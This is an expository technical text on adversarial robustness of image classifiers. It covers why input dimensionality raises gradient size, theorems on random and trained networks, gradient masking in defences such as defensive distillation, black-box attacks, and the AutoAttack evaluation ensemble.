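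The estimate is poor for the example network with one score. At $(1, 1)$ the score is 1.5 and its gradient is $(1, 0.5)$, so the estimate is $1.5/1.5 = 1.0$, but a budget of about 0.26 is enough to bring the score to zero. They differ because the second hidden unit switches on after a change of only 0.033 if the first input falls and the second rises. Beyond that point the gradient of the score is $(5, -1.5)$, whose ℓ1 norm is 6.5 instead of 1.5. The score has fallen only from 1.50 to 1.48 by then, and at the new rate it reaches zero after a further change of 0.23.

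Dividing the margin by the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball turns the estimate into a guarantee that no smaller perturbation can change the label. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this theorem in 2017, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues quote it. For the example network, the bound is $1.5/6.5 = 0.23$, just below the true value. For a real network, however, finding the largest gradient in the ball is about as hard as finding the worst perturbation.

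### Why the size of the loss gradient can mislead

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, so it is tempting to compare networks by its size. However, the loss depends on the scale of the logits, and the label does not. Multiplying the output weights of the example network by a constant gives the following results at $(1, 1)$:

| Output weights multiplied by | Score | ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | Margin divided by gradient | Budget for a first error |
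|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.069 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.274 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.0000046 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

All three networks give the same label to every input, and FGSM computes the same perturbation for each network. But the third network's loss gradient is about 60,000 times smaller than the second's, which wrongly suggests that the third is much safer.

Writing the loss gradient in terms of the margins shows where the difference comes from:

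$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, \nabla_x m_j(x).$$

The loss gradient weights each margin's gradient by the probability $p_j$ of the wrong class. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the margins ten times steeper, but if the network classifies the image correctly, it also becomes far more confident, so the probabilities $p_j$ shrink much faster than the margin gradients grow, and the loss gradient shrinks. On an image that the network gets wrong, larger logits make the loss gradient larger.

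Ordinary training continually changes this scale. For a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks, two groups of researchers proved in 2019 and 2020 that once the logistic loss is low enough, continued training drives it to zero by making the weights grow without limit while their relative sizes settle. The loss gradients at the training points then shrink toward zero, although the decision boundary hardly moves.

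This is compatible with the close link that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between the average loss gradient and vulnerability. They compared networks that shared an architecture and were trained on the same images for similar lengths of time, and they averaged over a test set that included uncertain and misclassified images. The link was less stable within a single training run, where the same rise in loss under attack corresponded to different falls in accuracy at different stages.

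### Why more inputs mean a larger gradient

The argument for a link between image size and vulnerability starts with a single linear unit that has $d$ inputs. (Most of this literature writes $d$ for the number of inputs.) Standard initialisation gives it random weights with a variance proportional to $1/d$, so a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. The gradient of the output is the list of weights, so its ℓ1 norm is about

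$$d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

The output stays the same size while the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows, so the distance to an error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

For deeper networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues count paths. Suppose that a network has $d$ inputs, hidden layers of $a$ and $b$ ReLU units, and one logit. A path from a given pixel to the logit passes through one unit in each hidden layer, so there are $ab$ paths. The derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel is the sum of the products of the weights along those paths, leaving out any path with a unit that is off. With independent weights of mean zero, the cross-terms average out and only the squares remain. The standard scheme for ReLU networks, He initialisation, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and each ReLU is off about half the time. The mean squared derivative is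 therefore

$$ab \times \frac{2}{d} \times \frac{2}{a} \times \frac{2}{b} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{d}.$$

The widths $a$ and $b$ cancel. Adding layers adds factors that cancel in the same way, so each derivative is still of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the ℓ1 norm is still of order $\sqrt{d}$. This is the basis for the paper's claim that vulnerability at the start of training hardly depends on architecture.

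A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many as the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image, so the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient should be 7 times as large. To first order, a change of about 1.1 grey levels per pixel in the large image moves the logits as much as a change of 8 levels in the small one.

Changing the norm does not remove the effect. Under these assumptions, the ℓ2 norm of a logit's gradient is independent of $d$, but an ℓ2 budget that allows the same change per pixel has to grow as $\sqrt{d}$, so the total change in the logit is the same.

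The proof assumes that:

- every hidden unit has a ReLU, which is off half the time regardless of the weights;
- the units form layers, and no path crosses the same layer twice;
- the weights have mean zero and the He variance, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within a unit;
- every pixel connects to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes.

Fully connected networks meet the last condition exactly, and convolutional networks meet it except at the edges of the image. The assumption about the ReLUs is a good approximation at the start of training. After training, any of the assumptions about the weights may fail.

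Average pooling, a common component, is an exception to the rule. An average-pooling layer replaces a small patch of units with their mean, so each unit in a patch of four gets a fixed weight of 1/4, while random weights for four inputs would be of order 1/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that each such layer halves the gradient at initialisation. They then trained 60 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 20 each with average pooling, max-pooling and strided convolutions. Those with average pooling were more robust than the others, at nearly the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted, because training increased the average-pooling networks' gradients about tenfold.

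### Does the growth survive training?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on trained networks. The first, on CIFAR-10 images at their normal size, showed the close link between gradient size and vulnerability to PGD. The networks ranked in much the same order of vulnerability under FGSM, single-step and iterative ℓ2 attacks, and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were also almost exactly proportional across networks.

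The second set of experiments varied the number of inputs. The team enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters, and spread out the filters so they covered the same part of the picture at every size. The PGD budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one grey level. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theory predicts, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples slowed the growth and, when strong enough, stopped it.

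Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information. A network could average each block of copies and then behave exactly as it would on the small image, with an input gradient of the same ℓ1 norm, so the extra vulnerability must come from the network and its training. A fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent does not learn this averaging. The gradient for its first-layer weights is $\delta^{(1)} x^{\top}$, so the weights on copies of the same pixel always get the same update, and the random differences between their starting values never go away. These differences don't affect the network's output on training images, where the copies always have equal values, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. This may also explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no such growth in their linear classifiers, if those classifiers had no random starting weights.

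The same feature makes the experiment a poor guide to real photographs, where neighbouring pixels differ. The team therefore built a set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels a side, and shrank them instead. Vulnerability depended on size in essentially the same way. Both experiments used plain convolutional networks, and the theorems do not cover residual networks, in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Those connections have a fixed weight of 1, which violates the assumption about the variance. The team expects the principle to apply to residual networks too but does not prove it.

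Longer training also increased vulnerability on the images enlarged to 256 pixels. After about 50 passes through the data, the test loss and vulnerability both started to rise, although the test error kept falling. Loss gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. Larger logits could explain these opposite trends, but not the increase in vulnerability, which is measured by counting changed labels. The team suggests that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation.

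The gradients at the original test images were on average only about half as large as those between the images and their adversarial versions.

### Theorems about random networks

The path-counting argument gives the typical size of the gradient, but it does not show that following the gradient leads to an error, because a ReLU network could be steep at one point and level off right after it. Several groups have proved that networks with random weights almost never level off this way.

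Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, trace the effect to a property of linear functions. Take $f(x) = w^{\top}x$, where $w$ is a random vector of length 1 and $x$ has $d$ values and length $\sqrt{d}$. Because $w$ is usually almost perpendicular to $x$, $|f(x)|$ is only about 1. The gradient has length 1, so a step of length about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\| \approx 1$ changes the sign of $f(x)$. For $d = 150{,}528$, that step is about 0.26% of the input's length.

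As in Daniely and Mehalel's proof, a network also has this weakness if its gradient barely changes over such a short step. For smooth two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues show that the score and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the second derivative is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the linear prediction holds.

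Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Later papers relaxed that condition, and Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. All four results concern fully connected networks with Gaussian weights.

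| Theorem | Depth | Widths | Non-linear function | Movement along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Constant | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the last | ReLU | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat more than $d$ | Smooth or ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Constant | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One step |
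| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers | Growing, with no upper limit | Nearly any continuous function | One step |

The distance needed in each case is $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, up to constants and slowly growing factors. The step follows the gradient rather than its sign because the theorems measure distance in the ℓ2 norm.

Montanari and Wu removed the width limit by proving a weaker property of the network. The earlier proofs show that the network is nearly linear throughout a ball around the input, but theirs shows only that it is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work. This settled an open question by showing that extremely wide random networks are no safer than merely wide ones.

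Depth makes a difference. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function. No small step then changes the sign of the output, but the network is useless. The scale of the input can matter too. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation function $\max(0, t - 1)$ with very small inputs, where every hidden unit is off and a slight perturbation changes nothing.

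For convolutional networks, Daniely and Mehalel's result requires that the number of channels not grow much from layer to layer. Image classifiers often go from 3 colour channels to 64 in the first layer, which may violate this condition. The proof excludes ReLUs, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for them too.

The theorems don't cover trained networks, but a small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that these are vulnerable too. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, with each image scaled to a Euclidean norm of 28. For most of 1,000 test cases, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. The theory for random networks suggests a distance of about 1.

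### What training does to a two-layer network

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the data. They study two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on $m$ inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

The robust network is built by hand, with one hidden unit per training input. If the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are exactly perpendicular, unit $j$ can have weights $2x_j/d$, a bias of −1 and an output weight equal to the label $y_j$. At $x_j$, this unit's pre-activation is $2 - 1 = 1$, while every other unit's is −1, so the others are off. Only unit $j$ contributes to the input gradient, which has length $2/\sqrt{d}$. Changing the label takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/4$, a quarter of the input's length.

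Training finds something different. The proof uses the result about growing weights, which also says that the relative sizes of the weights approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $f$ is the network's score, so training favours small weights that still give every training input a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call this preference the implicit bias of training because the loss does not explicitly include it. A linear classifier that achieves a large margin with small weights is robust, but in a two-layer network the preference for small weights can conflict with robustness.

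A network that computes the linear function $w^{\top}x$, with $w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i y_i x_i$, shows the conflict. It also gives every training input a score of exactly 1 on the correct side, and it needs only two hidden units. But its gradient combines all $m$ inputs and has length $\sqrt{m/d}$, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to change the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $m = 2{,}500$, the two networks compare as follows:

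| | One unit per training input | Shared linear function |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | About 5,000 | About 2 |
| Length of the input gradient | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Perturbation needed, for inputs of length 100 | More than 25 | 2 |

A preference for small weights strongly favours the second network. Vardi and colleagues prove that, for every network satisfying the first-order conditions, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the label of every training input, as long as each label has a fixed share of the data. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, subtracted from inputs labelled $+1$ and added to those labelled $-1$. It depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works on every network that training might produce.

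This result covers only training inputs and requires fewer of them than dimensions. In the team's experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels when the dataset was much larger, and making the network wider did not change the perturbation size needed. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network then classifies new data well, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes it misclassify nearly all of that data, while a robust network would require one of order $\sqrt{d}$.

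If the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, would be accurate and robust on the same data, so the network's vulnerability is hard to attribute to the data. Widening the network does not remove the vulnerability either, since the theorem holds for any width. But the setting is much simpler than image classification, because the data are linearly separable, the network has only two layers, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

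### Resolution, size and architecture in practice

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of image size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of architectures at each size, including some designed to be more robust. The ℓ2 distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Targeted attacks needed only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. The fall in distortion agrees with the $\sqrt{d}$ argument, and the tests covered many more kinds of network than the original experiments.

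It does not prove that the networks are to blame, because a rival theory puts the cause in the geometry of the data. In high dimensions, if a class spreads smoothly over the space of possible images, almost all of its members lie close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of that space. Shafahi and colleagues turned this into a theorem about every possible classifier. For a class whose region fills less than half the space, the chance that an image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a mean squared change of $\gamma$ per pixel is at least

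$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi d \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}},$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If $U$ stays bounded, this approaches 1 as $d$ grows. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the space as resolution rises. $U$ then grows exponentially as well, and the bound can become useless. That weakens the geometric explanation, but they leave open whether the remaining cause is the interplay of geometry and data or the design of the networks.

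A network's parameter count seems to matter much less than its number of inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports no correlation between parameter count and robustness across various image models. This is consistent with the path-counting argument, in which the widths cancel, although the study measures robustness by the spatial frequencies a model relies on rather than by attacking it.

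Vision transformers are a harder test for the claim that architecture hardly matters. They combine image patches through attention, with weights that depend on the image, and they also have skip connections, so the $\sqrt{d}$ theorems do not apply. According to the survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early reports that transformers were more robust often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When Bai and colleagues matched the training conditions in 2021, convolutional networks did at least as well as transformers against PGD. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites the same comparison and a 2022 study that also found no inherent advantage for transformers under standard training. It also cites a 2024 method that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks by adding a penalty during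 training.

By contrast, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* reports that three transformer-based models scored better than the convolutional networks as a group on its frequency-based measure, though it notes that the best convolutional networks can achieve comparable robustness. The matched PGD comparison is better evidence here because it tests gradient attacks directly and separates architecture from training. However, it does not measure margins or gradients, so it cannot show whether the two families have equally steep logits.

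Convolutional networks and transformers also share some of the input directions in which they are vulnerable. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested perturbations on networks other than the ones used to compute them. They used a budget of 16 grey levels and an attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image. Among adversarially trained models, perturbations from small convolutional networks cut the average accuracy of larger ones to 9.0%, and perturbations from transformers cut that of other transformers to 12.0%. Perturbations also transferred between the two families.

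Changes within one family of networks can have a clear effect. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a standard small transformer with a version that selects which patches to process. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the standard model kept 1.0% accuracy under PGD. The selective model kept 9.4% at its lowest patch limit, 3.8% at the next lowest and 1.3% at a medium one. Using fewer patches leaves the attacker fewer pixels to exploit, so this pattern is consistent with the $\sqrt{d}$ argument. However, selecting patches may also make the gradient less useful to PGD without making the model equally robust to other attacks.

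## When the gradient is missing or misleading

FGSM and PGD can fail on a network that is easy to fool. If the computed gradient is zero, random or points the wrong way, the attack makes little progress, and measuring robustness with it gives too high a figure. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who doesn't have the weights faces a similar problem because they can't compute the gradient.

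### Gradients that round to zero

The error signal at the output is the softmax probabilities minus the label, so all its entries are tiny when a network is confident and right. With two classes and a logit gap of 120, the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-120}$, or $8 \times 10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Backpropagation then multiplies this zero by the weights, so the input gradient is also zero.

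The example network with one score behaves this way if its output weights are 80 times larger. The score at $(1, 1)$ rises from 1.5 to 120, and the computed gradient becomes $(0, 0)$. FGSM returns the input unchanged, and PGD never moves if it starts there. Yet a budget of about 0.26 is still enough to change the label, as it was before the scaling. Dividing the score by 80 before computing the loss restores the gradient $(-0.182, -0.091)$.

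At smaller gaps, between about 17 and 103, the wrong class's probability is still above zero, but the true class's rounds to exactly 1. The true class's entry in the error signal is then 0, when it should be the negative of the wrong class's entry. Suppose the true class's logit has the gradient $(3, 1)$ and the wrong class's logit has $(1, -1)$. The loss gradient should point along $(1, -1) - (3, 1) = (-2, -2)$, but the computed one points along $(1, -1)$. An FGSM step in that direction raises both logits by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change.

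Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, had this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature, and uses that network's probabilities as labels for the training images. It then trains a second network of the same shape on those labels, again dividing by $T$. At test time the second network runs without the division, so its logits are about $T$ times as large as usual. Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ1 norm of 482 for the logits at $T = 100$, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

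In the original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between two logits, which keeps a useful slope however confident the network is. Their targeted attacks then succeeded on every image, and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found on MNIST was unrelated to the temperature. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 change needed rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but even 0.60 is a very small change to an image. They could not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after they divided the logits by $T$.

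Hidden units can saturate too. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) adds a training penalty, inspired by the switch-like branches of real neurons, that pushes each unit into the flat part of its activation function. A ReLU is flat below zero, and a sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0 or 1. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, networks trained this way kept between 94.4% and 98.5% accuracy under FGSM, while ordinary networks kept at most 5.6%.

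The backward pass multiplies the error signal by the sigmoid's derivative, $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$. At $z = 20$, the sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed derivative is 0. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) report training a saturated sigmoid network for which every entry of the input gradient was exactly zero on 97.9% of the images.

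They then made the sigmoids less steep, which hardly changes outputs that are already close to 0 or 1, and computed the gradient on this altered copy. The resulting FGSM images cut the original network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%. For a saturated ReLU network, scaling down the logits similarly cut accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they claim only that numerical failure could explain the published robustness. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type with the best published result. Nayebi and Ganguli had tried stronger iterative attacks, but these also depend on gradients and could have failed for the same reason.

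### Rescaling the loss

If large logits spoil the gradient, the attacker can shrink them first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, work out by how much. When the attacker multiplies all the logits by $c$, the part of the gradient that closes the gap to the runner-up class is proportional to

$$c\,\big(1 - p_1(c)\big),$$

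where $p_1(c)$ is the top class's probability after scaling. If $c$ is too large, the bracket vanishes, and if $c$ is too small, the whole product does. Yu and colleagues treat the rounding error as having a fixed maximum size, so it matters least where the product is largest. With two classes and a gap of $\Delta$, the product is $c/(1 + e^{c\Delta})$, which peaks when the scaled gap $c\Delta$ is about 1.28. With more classes, the best value depends on the other logits, and the attack recalculates it at every step.

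An experiment used 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to attack 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks. One network, from a defence based on neural level sets, appeared to have a robust accuracy of 79.12% under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but only 40.12% under the rescaled loss. On the other 14 networks, the accuracies under the two losses differed by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues attribute all these gains to smaller floating-point errors. That explanation fits the first network, where Croce and Hein had already found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. The smaller gains could have another cause, because rescaling changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, which would change the direction of the attack even in exact arithmetic.

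Croce and Hein's own solution is a loss that does not depend on the scale at all, the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{s_y - \max_{i \ne y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}.$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 80 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The ratio requires at least three classes.

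### Jumps, randomness and long computations

Some defences contain components that have no useful derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers reported robustness to white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to each one defeated six completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defenders had chosen. Four of the seven show the range of causes:

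| Defence | Why the gradient fails | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Output changes in jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

A simple example of a jump is a preprocessing step that rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels. Its graph is a staircase, with a slope of zero on each stair and no slope at the edges, so the chain rule gives an input gradient of zero. But the rounded image $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so a straight line of slope 1 follows the staircase well. In backward-pass approximation, the attacker keeps the real staircase in the forward pass and uses the slope of the line in the backward pass:

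$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u) \quad \text{at } u = g(x).$$

If the example network first rounded its inputs to the nearest tenth, the true gradient at $(1, 1)$ would be zero, while the approximation would again give $(-0.182, -0.091)$. Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked much less well when they used the smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

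Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the network's linearity. Under the adapted attack, a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The encoded network was less robust because it had trained against a weaker attack.

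Random defences give a different gradient on every pass, so a step that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The attacker can instead target the average loss over random draws, estimating its gradient by averaging the gradients from $k$ passes. The random part of the gradient shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$, while the consistent part remains. Against a defence that randomly switches off units, ten passes per step were enough, at ten times the computation per step. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

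PixelDefend uses a generative model to change an image, over many steps, into a more typical one before classifying it. Backpropagating through all those steps multiplies many factors together, so the gradient can vanish or explode. The output is again close to the input, so the attacker can backpropagate as if the whole procedure were a line of slope 1. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, uses a similar idea, and the attack on it succeeded on 45% of the images.

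The two remaining defences were adversarial training, as developed by Mądry's group, and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below the published figures.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who cannot see the weights can attack a substitute model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and varied how strongly the first network misclassified the perturbed images. Once the wrong class's logit exceeded all others by about 20, nearly all the images also fooled the second network. Fooling a distilled network required a margin of 40, at which the success rate was 100%. The distilled network's gradients were almost always zero, but this didn't protect it because the attack never used them.

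If the target returns scores, the attacker can also estimate its gradient from queries. One method, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), moves all the pixels at once in a random direction $v$, whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta v_k) - L(x - \delta v_k)}{2\delta}\, v_k.$$

On average this equals the gradient when $\delta$ is small, but each pixel's estimate also contains noise from all the other pixels. If all $d$ derivatives are about the same size, the signal-to-noise ratio for one pixel is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 256 directions give a ratio of 0.29 and get about 61% of the signs right. To first order, a signed step then gains about 23% of what it would with the exact gradient. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same number of directions gives only 3% of that gain.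 Backpropagation gets every sign right with about as much computation as one extra forward pass.

Random search avoids gradients entirely. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a square patch at a random position, with the perturbation close to the limit of the budget. It keeps the change if the loss improves and otherwise tries another. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method.

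The costs differ greatly. These are typical settings from published tests, counting a backward pass as one forward pass:

| Attack | Access to the target | Cost per image, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 25 steps | Weights | 50 |
| PGD on a substitute, 25 steps | One query to check the result | 50, plus training the substitute |
| SPSA, 256 directions, 15 steps | Scores | 7,680 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 |
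| Boundary attack | Labels only | At least 25,000 |

The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and wanders along the decision boundary towards the original.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masking, and Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, extend the list. If the gradients are useful:

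- attacks with many steps should beat single-step attacks, and extra steps should help;
- white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, including transfer from a similar substitute;
- a larger budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%;
- random sampling in the ball should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.

An unlimited perturbation budget is a useful test because the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

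Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under each, along with the result of the AutoAttack ensemble:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
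| Against FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Clipped weight gradients | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained against FGSM is more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, and doubling the perturbation budget raises its accuracy to 88.5%. PGD and SPSA show that it has almost no robustness. When Gomes followed the gradient away from the original images, the loss of masked networks rose sharply at first and then quickly fell. The gradient in these networks is correct at the starting point but misleading for a step as long as FGSM's.

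No single check catches every case. The FGSM-trained network passed the unlimited-budget test, because PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The accuracy figures for adversarial interpolation look consistent under FGSM, PGD and SPSA, and only AutoAttack shows that they are far too high. The unlimited-budget test does hint at the problem, because PGD left that network with 4% accuracy instead of 0%.

Masking can also be accidental. Differentially private training protects the people in the training data by clipping each example's weight gradient and adding noise. An earlier study had found that some settings also seemed to make networks more robust. Boenisch and colleagues attacked such networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. With strong noise and a high clipping limit, PGD's success rate on one architecture stopped rising after about 10 steps and never reached 100%. It did not plateau this way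 on a second architecture. Adversarial examples also transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than the other way round. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that masking may explain the apparent robustness, and that private networks may be easier to attack.

### The AutoAttack ensemble

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a defence's evaluation would not depend on its designers' choice of attack or settings. It consists of:

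- Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the logit-ratio loss, run against nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also run against nine classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They fail in different ways, as four of the CIFAR-10 networks show. One is from Mądry's group, and the others are from defences that groups led by Pang, Xiao and Chan published in 2020. The budget is 8/255 or very close to it:

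| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang's group | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Xiao's group | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Chan's group | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

On the first network, the gradient attacks agree closely and random search is weaker, as expected when the gradients are useful. On the second, changing only the loss lowers the measured accuracy from 89.5% to zero. On the third, random search is the strongest attack and FAB fails on every image. The logit-ratio version is the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any network.

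AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It can still overestimate robustness, and Yu and colleagues cite work in which it did so for defences that combine several networks.

### Why text is different

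Image files store pixels as whole grey levels, but the levels are close together, so rounding a perturbed pixel moves it by only a small amount, at most half a level. Text has no such fine steps. A language model uses a table to replace each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can follow the exact gradient that backpropagation gives for those numbers, but the new point will rarely be the embedding of any word.

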